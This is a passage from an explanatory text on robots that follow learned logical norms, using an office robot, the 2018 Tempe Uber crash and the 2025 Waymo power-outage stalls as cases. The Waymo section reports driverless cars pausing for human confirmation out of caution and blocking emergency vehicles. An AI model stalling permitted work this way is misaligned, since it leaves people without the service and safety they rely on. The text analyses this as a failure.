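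This is an easy way to get negative examples without hurting or interrupting anyone. But the person answers a question about the word "talking", and the detector isn't involved. If the person is also thinking of signed conversations, as they may be, the learner will return the right formula but rely on a detector that can't recognize them. The guarantee also assumes that some formula over the given propositions is correct, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

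Restricting the questions to possible behavior also risks missing a difference between two formulas. If the model of the environment comes from recordings in which "talking" never appears, no trace the model allows distinguishes R2 from "true", so Roy and Huang's program treats the two formulas as equivalent and discards one without asking a question about them.

### Finding out why a rule never triggers

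Suppose the robot has completed 1,000 episodes in the signing office and "talking" has never appeared in a label. If the label appears in a share p of all episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the designers can say with 95 percent confidence that the label appears in fewer than about 0.3 percent of episodes (approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes). This limit applies to the label and does not yet limit how often people converse.

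Whether a count of zero is surprising depends on how often the designers expected the trigger to occur. If people converse in 12 percent of episodes and the detector works, the chance of no label in 1,000 episodes is almost zero. If the trigger is an emergency that occurs in one episode out of 1,000, the chance is 37 percent, and a rule about emergencies may well have gone unused simply because none occurred.

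There are three possible causes. People may not have conversations where the robot works, the detector may miss them, or the conversations may take a form that the definition of "talking" doesn't include. The designers can tell these causes apart in four steps.

1. Stage the situation. Two people have an ordinary spoken conversation beside the robot. If no label appears, the microphone or the software is faulty.
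2. Have people watch a random sample of recordings without seeing the labels. The instructions should ask whether anyone was having a conversation in the everyday sense, and should not repeat the designers' definition.
3. If they find conversations, calculate how good the detector could still be.
4. Compare each missed conversation with the written definition.

If people watch 100 recordings and find no conversations, conversations probably occur in fewer than 3 percent of episodes. To lower that bound to 0.3 percent, they would have to watch all 1,000 recordings.

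Now suppose they find 12 conversations, none of which the detector reported. A detector that catches a share r of conversations would miss all 12 with probability (1 − r)^12, so with 95 percent confidence

r < 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The detector catches fewer than about 22 percent of the conversations in this office. With only three conversations, the limit would be 63 percent, which is too high to be very useful. To show that the detector catches fewer than 5 percent, people would have to find 59 conversations that it missed. Like the earlier estimate of recall, these figures assume that the cases are independent.

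The fourth step can change the diagnosis. Suppose the designers defined "talking" as "two or more people speaking aloud within five meters", and nine of the 12 conversations were signed and three were spoken quietly. The detector was then right about the nine signed conversations, and the definition is at fault. The detector missed only the three quiet ones, so the upper limit on its detection rate goes back up to 63 percent, and the designers should stage more quiet conversations before concluding that it is faulty. If they had defined "talking" as "people are having a conversation", all 12 would be detector errors.

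| Cause | Result of staging a spoken conversation | What people find in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody converses where the robot works | The label appears | No conversations |
| The detector misses conversations | The label may not appear | Conversations that fit the written definition |
| The definition leaves some conversations out | The label appears | Conversations that don't fit the written definition |

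If the designers mainly want to know whether the robot has been interrupting people, they can check only the episodes in which it spoke. The robot can break R2 only while it is speaking, and its record of its own loudspeaker is reliable. If it spoke in 60 of the 1,000 episodes, people can watch all 60 and find every interruption. They shouldn't use these 60 to estimate the detection rate, though, because the sample leaves out conversations in which the robot kept quiet.

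### Trigger counts beside compliance rates

The invented figures below compare the signing office with one where people speak. Each robot has completed 1,000 episodes, and people have watched 100 of them, chosen at random.

| | Office where people speak | Office where people sign |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which R2 held | 988 (98.8%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Episodes in which the "talking" label appeared | 240 | 0 |
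| Of these, episodes in which R2 held | 228 (95%) | no cases |
| Episodes with a conversation among the 100 that people watched | 24 | 12 |
| Of these, episodes in which the robot interrupted | 1 | 12 |

A report with only the first row would rank the signing office higher, although the robot interrupted every conversation that people found there. The second row is enough to prevent this mistake, and it requires no new measurement because the program that checks R2 already evaluates the trigger at every step. It also gives the right denominator for the compliance rate. In the speaking office, the robot kept R2 in 95 percent of the episodes where the rule applied. The 98.8 percent figure is higher only because it includes 760 episodes in which the detector reported no conversation.

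A report should also give the number of episodes in which the robot spoke. If it had nothing to announce in any of the 240 episodes, R2 would have held in all of them, but that wouldn't show that the robot keeps quiet when it has something to say.

Trigger counts, like recall, need a separate figure for each group the designers know about. A high count also doesn't prove that the detector works. A radio in the lobby could have produced all 240 labels, and people would discover this only by watching some of the episodes in which the label appeared.

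## Recognizing situations the vocabulary does not cover

Counting how often each rule is triggered can expose a rule that never applies. But when a situation depends on something that no proposition expresses, there is no trigger to count, and the robot's compliance report looks normal.

Suppose the people in the office gather in the lobby to hold a minute's silence for a colleague who has died. The robot rolls up slowly and announces that the second-floor printer is working again. Its label during the announcement is {near, slow, speak}. The robot is moving slowly near people and nobody else is talking, so R1 and R2 hold at every step. The robot produces the same label trace when it greets a group of visitors.

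### Every input gets a label

The labeling function returns a label for every state, and none of the labels means "these words don't fit". The empty label comes closest, but the function also returns it whenever the robot drives quickly and silently down an empty corridor. An automaton built from the rules has a next state for each of the 16 labels, so a strange situation never halts it.

The minute's silence has the same label trace as an ordinary greeting, so any warning has to come from another source, such as the raw sensor data, the detectors' internal scores, or people.

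### Unfamiliar input and unnamed features

A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the system's training data. Whether it helps depends on what is unusual about the situation.

| | The vocabulary has the relevant proposition | The vocabulary lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The input looks familiar | A colleague walks past | People stand silently in the lobby to mourn |
| The input looks unfamiliar | A colleague walks past in a mascot costume | Smoke fills the corridor |

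The costume and the smoke should both get high scores. With the costume, "near" is still the right word, but its detector may miss the person. With the smoke, even perfect detectors would leave out the important fact.

The mourners should get a low score, because the camera has recorded people standing in the lobby thousands of times. A wet floor may get a low score too, since the cleaners mop every evening. A more sensitive novelty detector wouldn't solve this, and it would raise more alarms about new carpets and Christmas trees. A detector that flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs and receives ten a second will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To average one an hour, it would have to flag only one ordinary input in 36,000.

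*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) made an early case for caution about features that never came up in training. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt paths. When the robot reaches lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, and the robot may drive into it. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants only in places like those where she tested it. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt, so the robot can't tell whether she meant to penalize lava, and it plans a route around it. In simulations, this worked even when the designer had built no indicator for lava, but it requires that lava look different from the terrain in training and that another route exist.

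Disagreement between detectors is another possible signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated places that looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, although the two sensors had always agreed in training. Their robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In the signing office, a camera that recognizes signing would disagree with the microphone about "talking", which would alert the designers that their two tests for the word don't always match. The mourners would cause no such disagreement, because both devices would correctly report that nobody was conversing.

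Designers can also let a detector return "unknown" as a third truth value, which marks doubt about a proposition already in the vocabulary. Some classifiers have a catch-all class for objects that fit none of the others, which can mark a gap in the vocabulary itself. Either signal helps only if the robot responds to it sensibly.

### The class "other" in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the driving system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

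The system sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded those earlier positions. The class "other" had no typical goal, so the system assumed objects in it would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
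|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
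| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time. After each change of class, the system treated her as a new object with no history. When it kept one class long enough to predict her path, it predicted that she would move along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict a crossing from someone's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The detector error and the design gap both contributed, so fixing the design alone might not have saved her. Uber later changed the system so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk and would keep an object's earlier positions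 when its class changed.

People at the company knew about such crossings. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers. But the software's list of pedestrian goals did not include these crossings.

The system could have used the changing classes as a warning. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the class had changed twice and the car was 243 feet (74 m) away. Even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 m. However, a car that braked hard at every change of class might brake for no reason many times a day. Uber had similar worries about false alarms, so the system held back its braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Slowing down gently while an object's class keeps changing would be less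 disruptive.

### Corrections that no rule explains

People can object to things for which the robot has no proposition. For example, a colleague might push the robot away from the mourners or press its mute button. If the robot can determine that its existing rules don't explain the correction, it has evidence about a feature that none of its detectors covers.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure this for robot arms that learn what people want as a weighted sum of features. Let θ be a set of weights and C_θ(x) the cost that these weights give to a movement x. The robot assumes that people tend to choose cheap movements:

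P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C_θ(x))

The number β measures how closely the person follows the cost. At β = 0 all movements are equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the one with the lowest cost. Many methods fix β in advance and calculate only which θ is most probable. Since the probabilities of all the θ must add up to one, some θ will be the most probable even if every one of them explains the person's movements badly. Bobu and colleagues estimate β along with θ. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can conclude that it probably lacks a feature.

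In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot had three features: how efficient the movement was, how far the cup was from the table, and how far it was from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
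| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some demonstrations, high β for "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third row is the arm's version of the "evening" problem. From that starting position, some people who kept the arm away from their own bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the wrong feature explained their movements well. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and pooling all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. The last row shows a false alarm. The robot had the right feature, but by its definition the best movement lowered the cup to the table at once, and most people lowered it gradually.

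For corrections during a task, the full calculation was too slow, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. They compared the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight given to effort. If someone twists the robot's arm to hold the cup upright but the robot has only a feature for height, most of the effort appears wasted and β̂ is low. With 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when they corrected a feature the robot had (p = 0.0017).

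In a final study, also with 12 people, the robot learned less from a correction when its features were less likely to explain it. When the feature was missing, this robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every correction (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants' ratings of unwanted learning differed between the two methods. Their ratings of how well the robot completed or understood the task did not, which makes sense because detecting that a feature is missing doesn't give the robot that feature.

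The basic idea carries over to norm rules if the cost of a movement becomes the cost of breaking a rule. Suppose colleagues can override the office robot with two buttons, "speak" and "quiet". If breaking R2 costs 1 and keeping it costs 0, a person breaks it with probability 1/(1 + e^β). When a share v of the overrides during conversations break the rule, the best estimate is

β = ln((1 − v)/v)

With one such override in 30, β is 3.4. It falls to 1.4 with six in 30, because people made the robot warn others about spills, and would be zero with 15. The designers can calculate β for every rule up to a certain size and should suspect a missing proposition if the highest value is still low. Carelessness would be a poor explanation for six overrides, because if people press the wrong button 3 percent of the time, six or more wrong presses would occur in only about one in 4,300 sets of 30.

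The designers have to leave trivial rules such as "true" out of the comparison, because people satisfy them whichever button they press, so every β fits equally well. Bobu and colleagues had a related problem, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, and they solved it by fixing the length of θ. They also assumed that the robot knew where every object was, but in the office a faulty "talking" detector would lower β as well. A low value is therefore a reason to watch the recordings and doesn't prove that the vocabulary has a gap.

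Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some applications the robot may dismiss a correction it can't explain. Dismissing it protects what the robot has already learned, but would be a bad response to someone pulling the robot back from a group of mourners. The robot should obey the correction at once and store the episode for the designers, without learning from it yet.

### Too many questions in San Francisco

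A robot can also recognize a situation, have a suitable rule for it, and still fail because of how it handles uncertainty. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. Waymo had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

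Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, and a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure.

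No public evidence shows that Uber's or Waymo's system used learned temporal-logic norms. The two cases are relevant to norm rules because a robot that follows such rules also needs classes for what it detects and a plan for when it is unsure.

In March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). With all 70 on duty and 30 seconds per answer, they could handle 140 requests a minute. If every car requests help once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If 800 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits almost six minutes, and it may meet another dark traffic signal a block later. Staffing for average demand works only if cars need help independently of one another, which they don't in a power failure.

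Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its director of product management says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This gives the cars information they can't get from looking at one intersection, but it helps only in emergencies that someone at the company has recognized.

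### What to do when in doubt

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it suits a slow robot in a wide corridor, where it usually just makes a delivery late. But a stopped robot would be in the way if smoke filled the corridor and people had to get out. In San Francisco, some stalled cars also blocked other stalled cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A robot that may stop when unsure should therefore also have somewhere to go, such as the nearest wall or side room.

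A robot that acts on the most cautious reading can keep moving. If it can't tell whether a person is near, it assumes that one is and slows down, which delays it slightly. Designers who express norms as rewards can calculate a cautious plan in several ways. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions maximizing the worst-case reward and comparing each state with some baseline features.

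Minimizing the worst case causes trouble when each option is risky in a different way. If the robot can't tell whether the floor is wet, staying silent may let people slip, and speaking may interrupt them for nothing. Suppose again that a missed warning is ten times as bad as a needless interruption. The worst case is then 10 for silence and 1 for speaking, so the robot will interrupt every conversation where it can't rule out a spill. It can also choose only among readings that somebody has listed, and no reading of "near", "slow", "talking" and "speak" would have kept it quiet for the mourners.

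Asking a person brings in knowledge that the vocabulary lacks, but it requires staff and takes time. It fails when many robots ask at once, when the person answers wrongly, as with the school bus in Austin, or when there is no time to ask. Waymo's remote staff give advice but don't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Tempe, the system depended on a person in the driver's seat to intervene in an emergency. She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. A person who almost never has to intervene is likely to stop paying attention, so this fallback can become less reliable as the robot improves.

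The robot could also leave the decision to a learned model without explicit rules, such as a language model that receives the camera images. Such a model has words for mourning, smoke and wet floors. But nobody can read its decision as a rule and dispute it beforehand, which was a large part of the case for writing norms in logic. There is little direct evidence on this fallback. The language models in NormGym inferred hidden norms poorly, but those norms were arbitrary. A model would probably do better with a minute's silence, because people have often described it in writing.

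It also matters when the robot consults the model. A robot that does so only after a novelty alarm won't consult it about the mourners. The designers could instead run the model all the time and have it flag any episode where it classifies something the rules allow as unacceptable. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary episodes and correctly flags one episode in 1,000 for a real gap. About ten of every eleven flags would then be false, which is too many for a robot that stops at each one. But designers looking for missing propositions would have to watch about 11 recordings instead of 1,000.

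## Adding and redefining propositions after a failure

Suppose the designers watch a recording of the robot standing silently in a corridor while two colleagues, deep in conversation, walk into a spill. Several faults could have caused this, and a repair for the wrong one may hide the real fault.

### Four questions about a bad episode

The designers can ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no".

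1. Were the labels right? Somebody watches the recording and applies the written definitions at every step. If correct labels would have led to better behavior, the designers retrain the detector.
2. Do the definitions fit? The labels may follow a definition that differs from what people mean by the word. The designers then redefine the proposition.
3. Can the vocabulary express what was wrong? The designers look for an episode with the same labels that people judged the other way. If they find one, they add a proposition.
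4. Is the rule right? If the labels do differ between the good and the bad episodes, some formula can separate them, and the designers relearn the rule with the bad episode included.

| What the recording shows | First "no" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The robot creeps past a coat stand | Labels | Retrain the detector for "near" |
| The robot talks over people who are signing, and the definition of "talking" requires speech | Definition | Redefine "talking" |
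| The robot keeps quiet while people walk into a spill | Vocabulary | Add "hazard" |
| The same, but "hazard" is in the vocabulary and the learner made an exception for evenings instead | Rule | Relearn with a daytime warning in the records |

The order matters because a detector's miss in one episode may be the only reason two label traces match. A new proposition would then separate the episodes but leave the detector broken. In the spill case, the labels are right, and the two colleagues are having a conversation by anyone's definition. The records also include episodes with exactly the same labels in which the robot was right to keep quiet, so the fault is in the vocabulary, which can't distinguish those episodes from the spill.

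Before any repair, the designers should check that other people agree the robot did something wrong. After each repair, they should run the recording of the episode through the system again, because an episode can have more than one fault, as the crash in Tempe did.

### Contradictions that force a new feature

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that starts with no vocabulary and builds one from contradictions. An ethicist enters a case of two possible actions, says which is better, and lists the features that matter, each with a whole number for how strongly it is present or absent. The program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's, then looks for a principle that agrees with every case so far.

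Two of the example cases are about whether a car should take control from a speeding driver. In one, the driver is taking a passenger to a hospital, and the car should leave him alone. In the other, the driver has no excuse, and the car should take over. Suppose the description had only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, each either −1 or 1. Taking control would be (−1, 1) and leaving the driver alone would be (1, −1) in both cases, so no principle based only on these features could give both verdicts.

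When the program detects such a contradiction, the ethicist can add a feature or allow a wider range of numbers for an existing one. In the published example, the ethicist adds "prevention of imminent harm to persons" for the hospital case, and gives the other driver's speeding a 2 because he greatly exceeds the limit.

The wider range alone would have removed the contradiction, but the car would then take over from anyone who drove very fast to a hospital. A contradiction proves that something is missing from the description but doesn't identify it, so the ethicist can still pick a feature that fits only by coincidence, as "evening" did in the office.

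Adding features doesn't help if the principle is wrong. The principle from all six driving cases has five conditions, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them, such as staying in the lane better than the other action or preventing more harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, then under this principle taking control is preferable to leaving the driver alone, and vice versa. The existing features are enough to settle this, so the repair is to add another case. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything.

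They tested principles from four domains by comparing the program's answers with those of five ethicists, who agreed with it on 123 of 140 answers. But 60 percent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112, or 85 percent. The test also did not evaluate detectors, because people supplied all the numbers.

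### What a program can invent by itself

GenEth finds its principles with inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Some ILP systems can also define new terms, which is called predicate invention. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) gives the classic example of learning "grandparent" from only "mother" and "father". The system can invent a predicate, here called inv, and write:

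grandparent(A, B) ← inv(A, C) and inv(C, B)
inv(A, B) ← mother(A, B)
inv(A, B) ← father(A, B)

People would call the invented predicate inv "parent". Without it, the system needs four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) measures a program's size by its number of literals, which are single statements like mother(A, B). Inventing inv reduces the size from 12 to 7.

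The new predicate contains no new information, though, because "mother" and "father" determine it. Similarly, any proposition that a program defines from the office robot's existing labels will have the same value in two episodes with the same label trace. Such a proposition may shorten a rule, but it can't lower the error floor. A program could define "meeting" from "talking" and "evening", but not "hazard" from the original four propositions.

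*Theory reconstruction* (2016) mentions older work that invented predicates for exceptions to learned rules. In the office, this approach could produce the rule G((talking ∧ ¬exception) → ¬speak), where "exception" holds in the six episodes when people accepted a warning. The rule fits those six, but "exception" is only a list of past episodes, so the robot cannot tell whether it holds at the next spill.

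The missing information has to come from the sensors or from people. Language models can propose candidate propositions. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model compares a success and a failure that the robot's current vocabulary can't explain and suggests a predicate to separate them. The system keeps the predicate only if it scores well enough on all the recorded data.

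### Teaching the robot a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person demonstrates the missing feature directly. A robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates β, which measures how well its features explain the correction. If β is too low, the robot asks the person for "feature traces". The person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

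The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker along each trace. It trains a neural network φ, which gives every state s a value between 0 and 1, using

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Every pair of states in a trace is a training example. The average trace had 39 states, which make 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000 comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to adjust the weight.

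An expert taught six features this way on a real robot arm with seven joints, including distance from the table and keeping the cup upright. Most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones. In three tasks with one feature missing, the method estimated the true reward more accurately than a network that learned from demonstrations of the whole task. This held for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states.

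Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their results were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. They didn't differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

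However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach. A colleague who presses "speak" near a spill would first have to work out that the spill was the reason, and that the robot didn't know about it. Bobu and colleagues expect people to have trouble teaching something as abstract as comfort. The robot also received the positions of all objects as numbers, so it didn't have to find the laptop in an image.

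To teach the robot "hazard", it is probably better to start with labeled images of many hazards. Traces leading away from one spill would teach it about distance from that spill, and the designers would need separate traces for a loose cable. Traces suit propositions like "near", which depend on a quantity that changes gradually, although the designers would still have to choose a threshold.

### Exceptions people can refine

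When the vocabulary already has the right word, a learner may only need to revise its rules. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns traffic norms by alternating between two programs. One learns by trial and error to reach a goal and proposes actions that no expert took. The other uses ILP to turn these actions into general prohibitions, which become penalties in the first program's reward.

The simulated car first learned to stay on the road. Deane and Ray then added expert records from a larger map where a pothole blocked the road. If "stay on the road" were absolute, the car could never get past. Because breaking the rule only incurred a penalty, the car learned to avoid the pothole by briefly leaving the road, then drove on to its goal. A person can also reject a proposed rule, add an informative example, or direct the search toward rules that mention potholes.

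This works because beforePothole was already among the available predicates. Deane and Ray give no success rates, so the example shows only that the approach is possible. Newer rules get larger penalties, which suits an exception learned after the general rule. If the exception were learned first, the car might prefer to drive through the pothole.

### Adding "hazard" to the office robot

The designers decide that "hazard" holds when something near people may injure them unless somebody warns them. They want to replace R2 with

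G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak)

The old records have no labels for "hazard", so people have to watch the original recordings again. If the designers kept only the label traces, they can't use those records. The labelers should cover all 100 judged episodes, not just the six warnings, and they shouldn't know the verdicts. If they know the verdicts, they may see a hazard wherever somebody accepted an interruption, and the new proposition will fit the verdicts regardless of how it is defined.

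Next, the designers measure the detector. The robot spoke during a conversation in 30 of the judged episodes, and in six of those it was giving a warning. The last row below uses the error rates of the published hazard detector described earlier (about 15 percent misses and 20 percent false alarms) and assumes that the detector makes one decision per episode.

| Rule | Warnings forbidden | Unwelcome interruptions allowed | Total errors | Cost if a lost warning counts ten times |
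|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| No rule about speaking | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Revised rule, perfect detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revised rule, published error rates | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 14 |

Counting all errors equally, the revision achieves almost nothing with this detector. It is still worth making if lost warnings matter more than interruptions.

When the detector misses a spill, the revised rule forbids the warning, as R2 did. A false alarm does new harm, because the revised rule then permits an interruption that R2 would have prevented.

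The designers can now relearn the rule, preferably from the hand labels so that the detector's errors don't affect the formula. The fifth proposition increases the number of possible simple trigger-and-consequence rules from 648 to 2,430. After relearning, the designers should repeat the vacuity tests and stage a spill if the robot hasn't yet used the exception.

The revised rule also only permits a warning. A robot that silently watches people walk into a spill satisfies it, so the designers may need another rule, such as

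G((near ∧ hazard) → F speak)

This requires the robot to say something before the episode ends, which may be too late, and anything it says would count, even if it is unrelated to the hazard. A false alarm also now obliges the robot to speak, whereas the revised R2 only allowed it to. The designers have to test both rules again each time they change the definition of "hazard" or its detector.

The designers should also test the rules that don't mention the new or redefined proposition. R1 still makes the robot drive slowly near people, so it may arrive at the spill too late to warn anyone. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes this problem in older rule-based systems, where engineers could add a rule separately but couldn't be sure it would have no unintended effects elsewhere. The designers can save the episode that prompted each change and rerun all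 the saved episodes after the next change.

### The same rule with a new meaning

Adding a proposition visibly changes a formula, but redefining one does not. If "talking" used to mean "two or more people speaking aloud" and now includes signing, R2 has the same symbols but forbids interruptions that it used to allow. People who approved the old rule haven't approved this one, even if they probably would. The robot's old compliance rate of 100 percent in the signing office isn't comparable with any later figure.

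A new definition that repairs one rule can damage another. Suppose the robot fails to greet visitors because "near" means under 88 cm, so the designers raise the limit to 147 cm. R1 also uses "near", and two of the four recorded approaches that satisfied R1 at 88 cm violate it at 147 cm. Adding a separate proposition for "at conversation distance" would repair the greeting without affecting R1. If the designers redefine a word, they can evaluate the old recordings under both definitions and have people review every episode whose verdict changes.

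de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats a more general form of this problem. An agent has a goal stated in terms of its model of the world, then replaces the model with a better one. He imagines an agent that must maintain a temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

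He proposes constructing a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the expected value of U over the old states to which φ assigns it. A program chooses φ and a map in the other direction so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched the two ends correctly, so the agent still went to the right end. The map matched the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the agent would have valued standing in the middle cell about half as much as reaching the goal. We can't tell from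 the corridor's structure whether that is what anyone wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large models.

The obvious way to map the office robot's new labels to the old ones is to delete "hazard". This preserves R2 exactly, including the ban on warnings. Such a translation is useful when designers want to keep a norm after changing the vocabulary, but here they added "hazard" because the norm was wrong.

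### Whether the exceptions ever end

After adding "hazard", the designers may also need "mourning", "asleep" and "on a call with a client". The case for adding propositions one at a time is strongest if the work decreases over time. Medical laboratories provide some evidence of such a decrease from their use of ripple-down rules, a method in which experts add a rule whenever the system they are using gets a case wrong. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that one set of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of work in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours over eight years, or two minutes per rule. The source isn't neutral, since it promotes the method and discloses that Paul Compton, one of the method's originators, has a small shareholding in the company whose software the laboratories use.

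The work got smaller but didn't stop. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) likewise found in the company's logs that experts kept adding knowledge for years. These experts also had an easier task than the office robot's designers. A pathologist mostly picks out features of measurements that the laboratory has already made, whereas to add "mourning" the designers would have to build a new detector and relabel the old records.

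Koopman (2018) gives an argument against relying on this process in slides on testing self-driving cars. He imagines two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see each kind about ten times and could fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Engineers would see only 1 percent of them in the same testing, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In a blog post earlier that year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that cars must also detect when they encounter a surprise. Designers can accept that conclusion and still add propositions for failures that recur.

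The failure rate is the same in both cases at the start, but the number of repeats is very different. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of failures)

After a billion miles, the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause would be close to zero in Koopman's first case and about 99 percent in his second. If the designers have sorted 40 office failures by cause and only four causes have occurred just once, the estimate is 10 percent, so adding propositions is still worthwhile. If 30 causes have occurred just once, the estimate is 75 percent, and the designers would do better to work on fallbacks or restrict where the robot works.

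The estimate depends on how the designers sort the failures. A spill, a loose cable and a broken window are three kinds under narrow definitions but one kind under "hazard". Broad propositions shorten the list of exceptions, but their detectors must recognize more varied situations. The designers can test a broad proposition's detector on kinds of hazard that were absent from training, and compare verdicts on episodes recorded after the change. If each addition reduces errors on new episodes without making correct earlier verdicts wrong, that is evidence for continuing. If each addition fixes only the episode that prompted it, the list is probably too long to finish.
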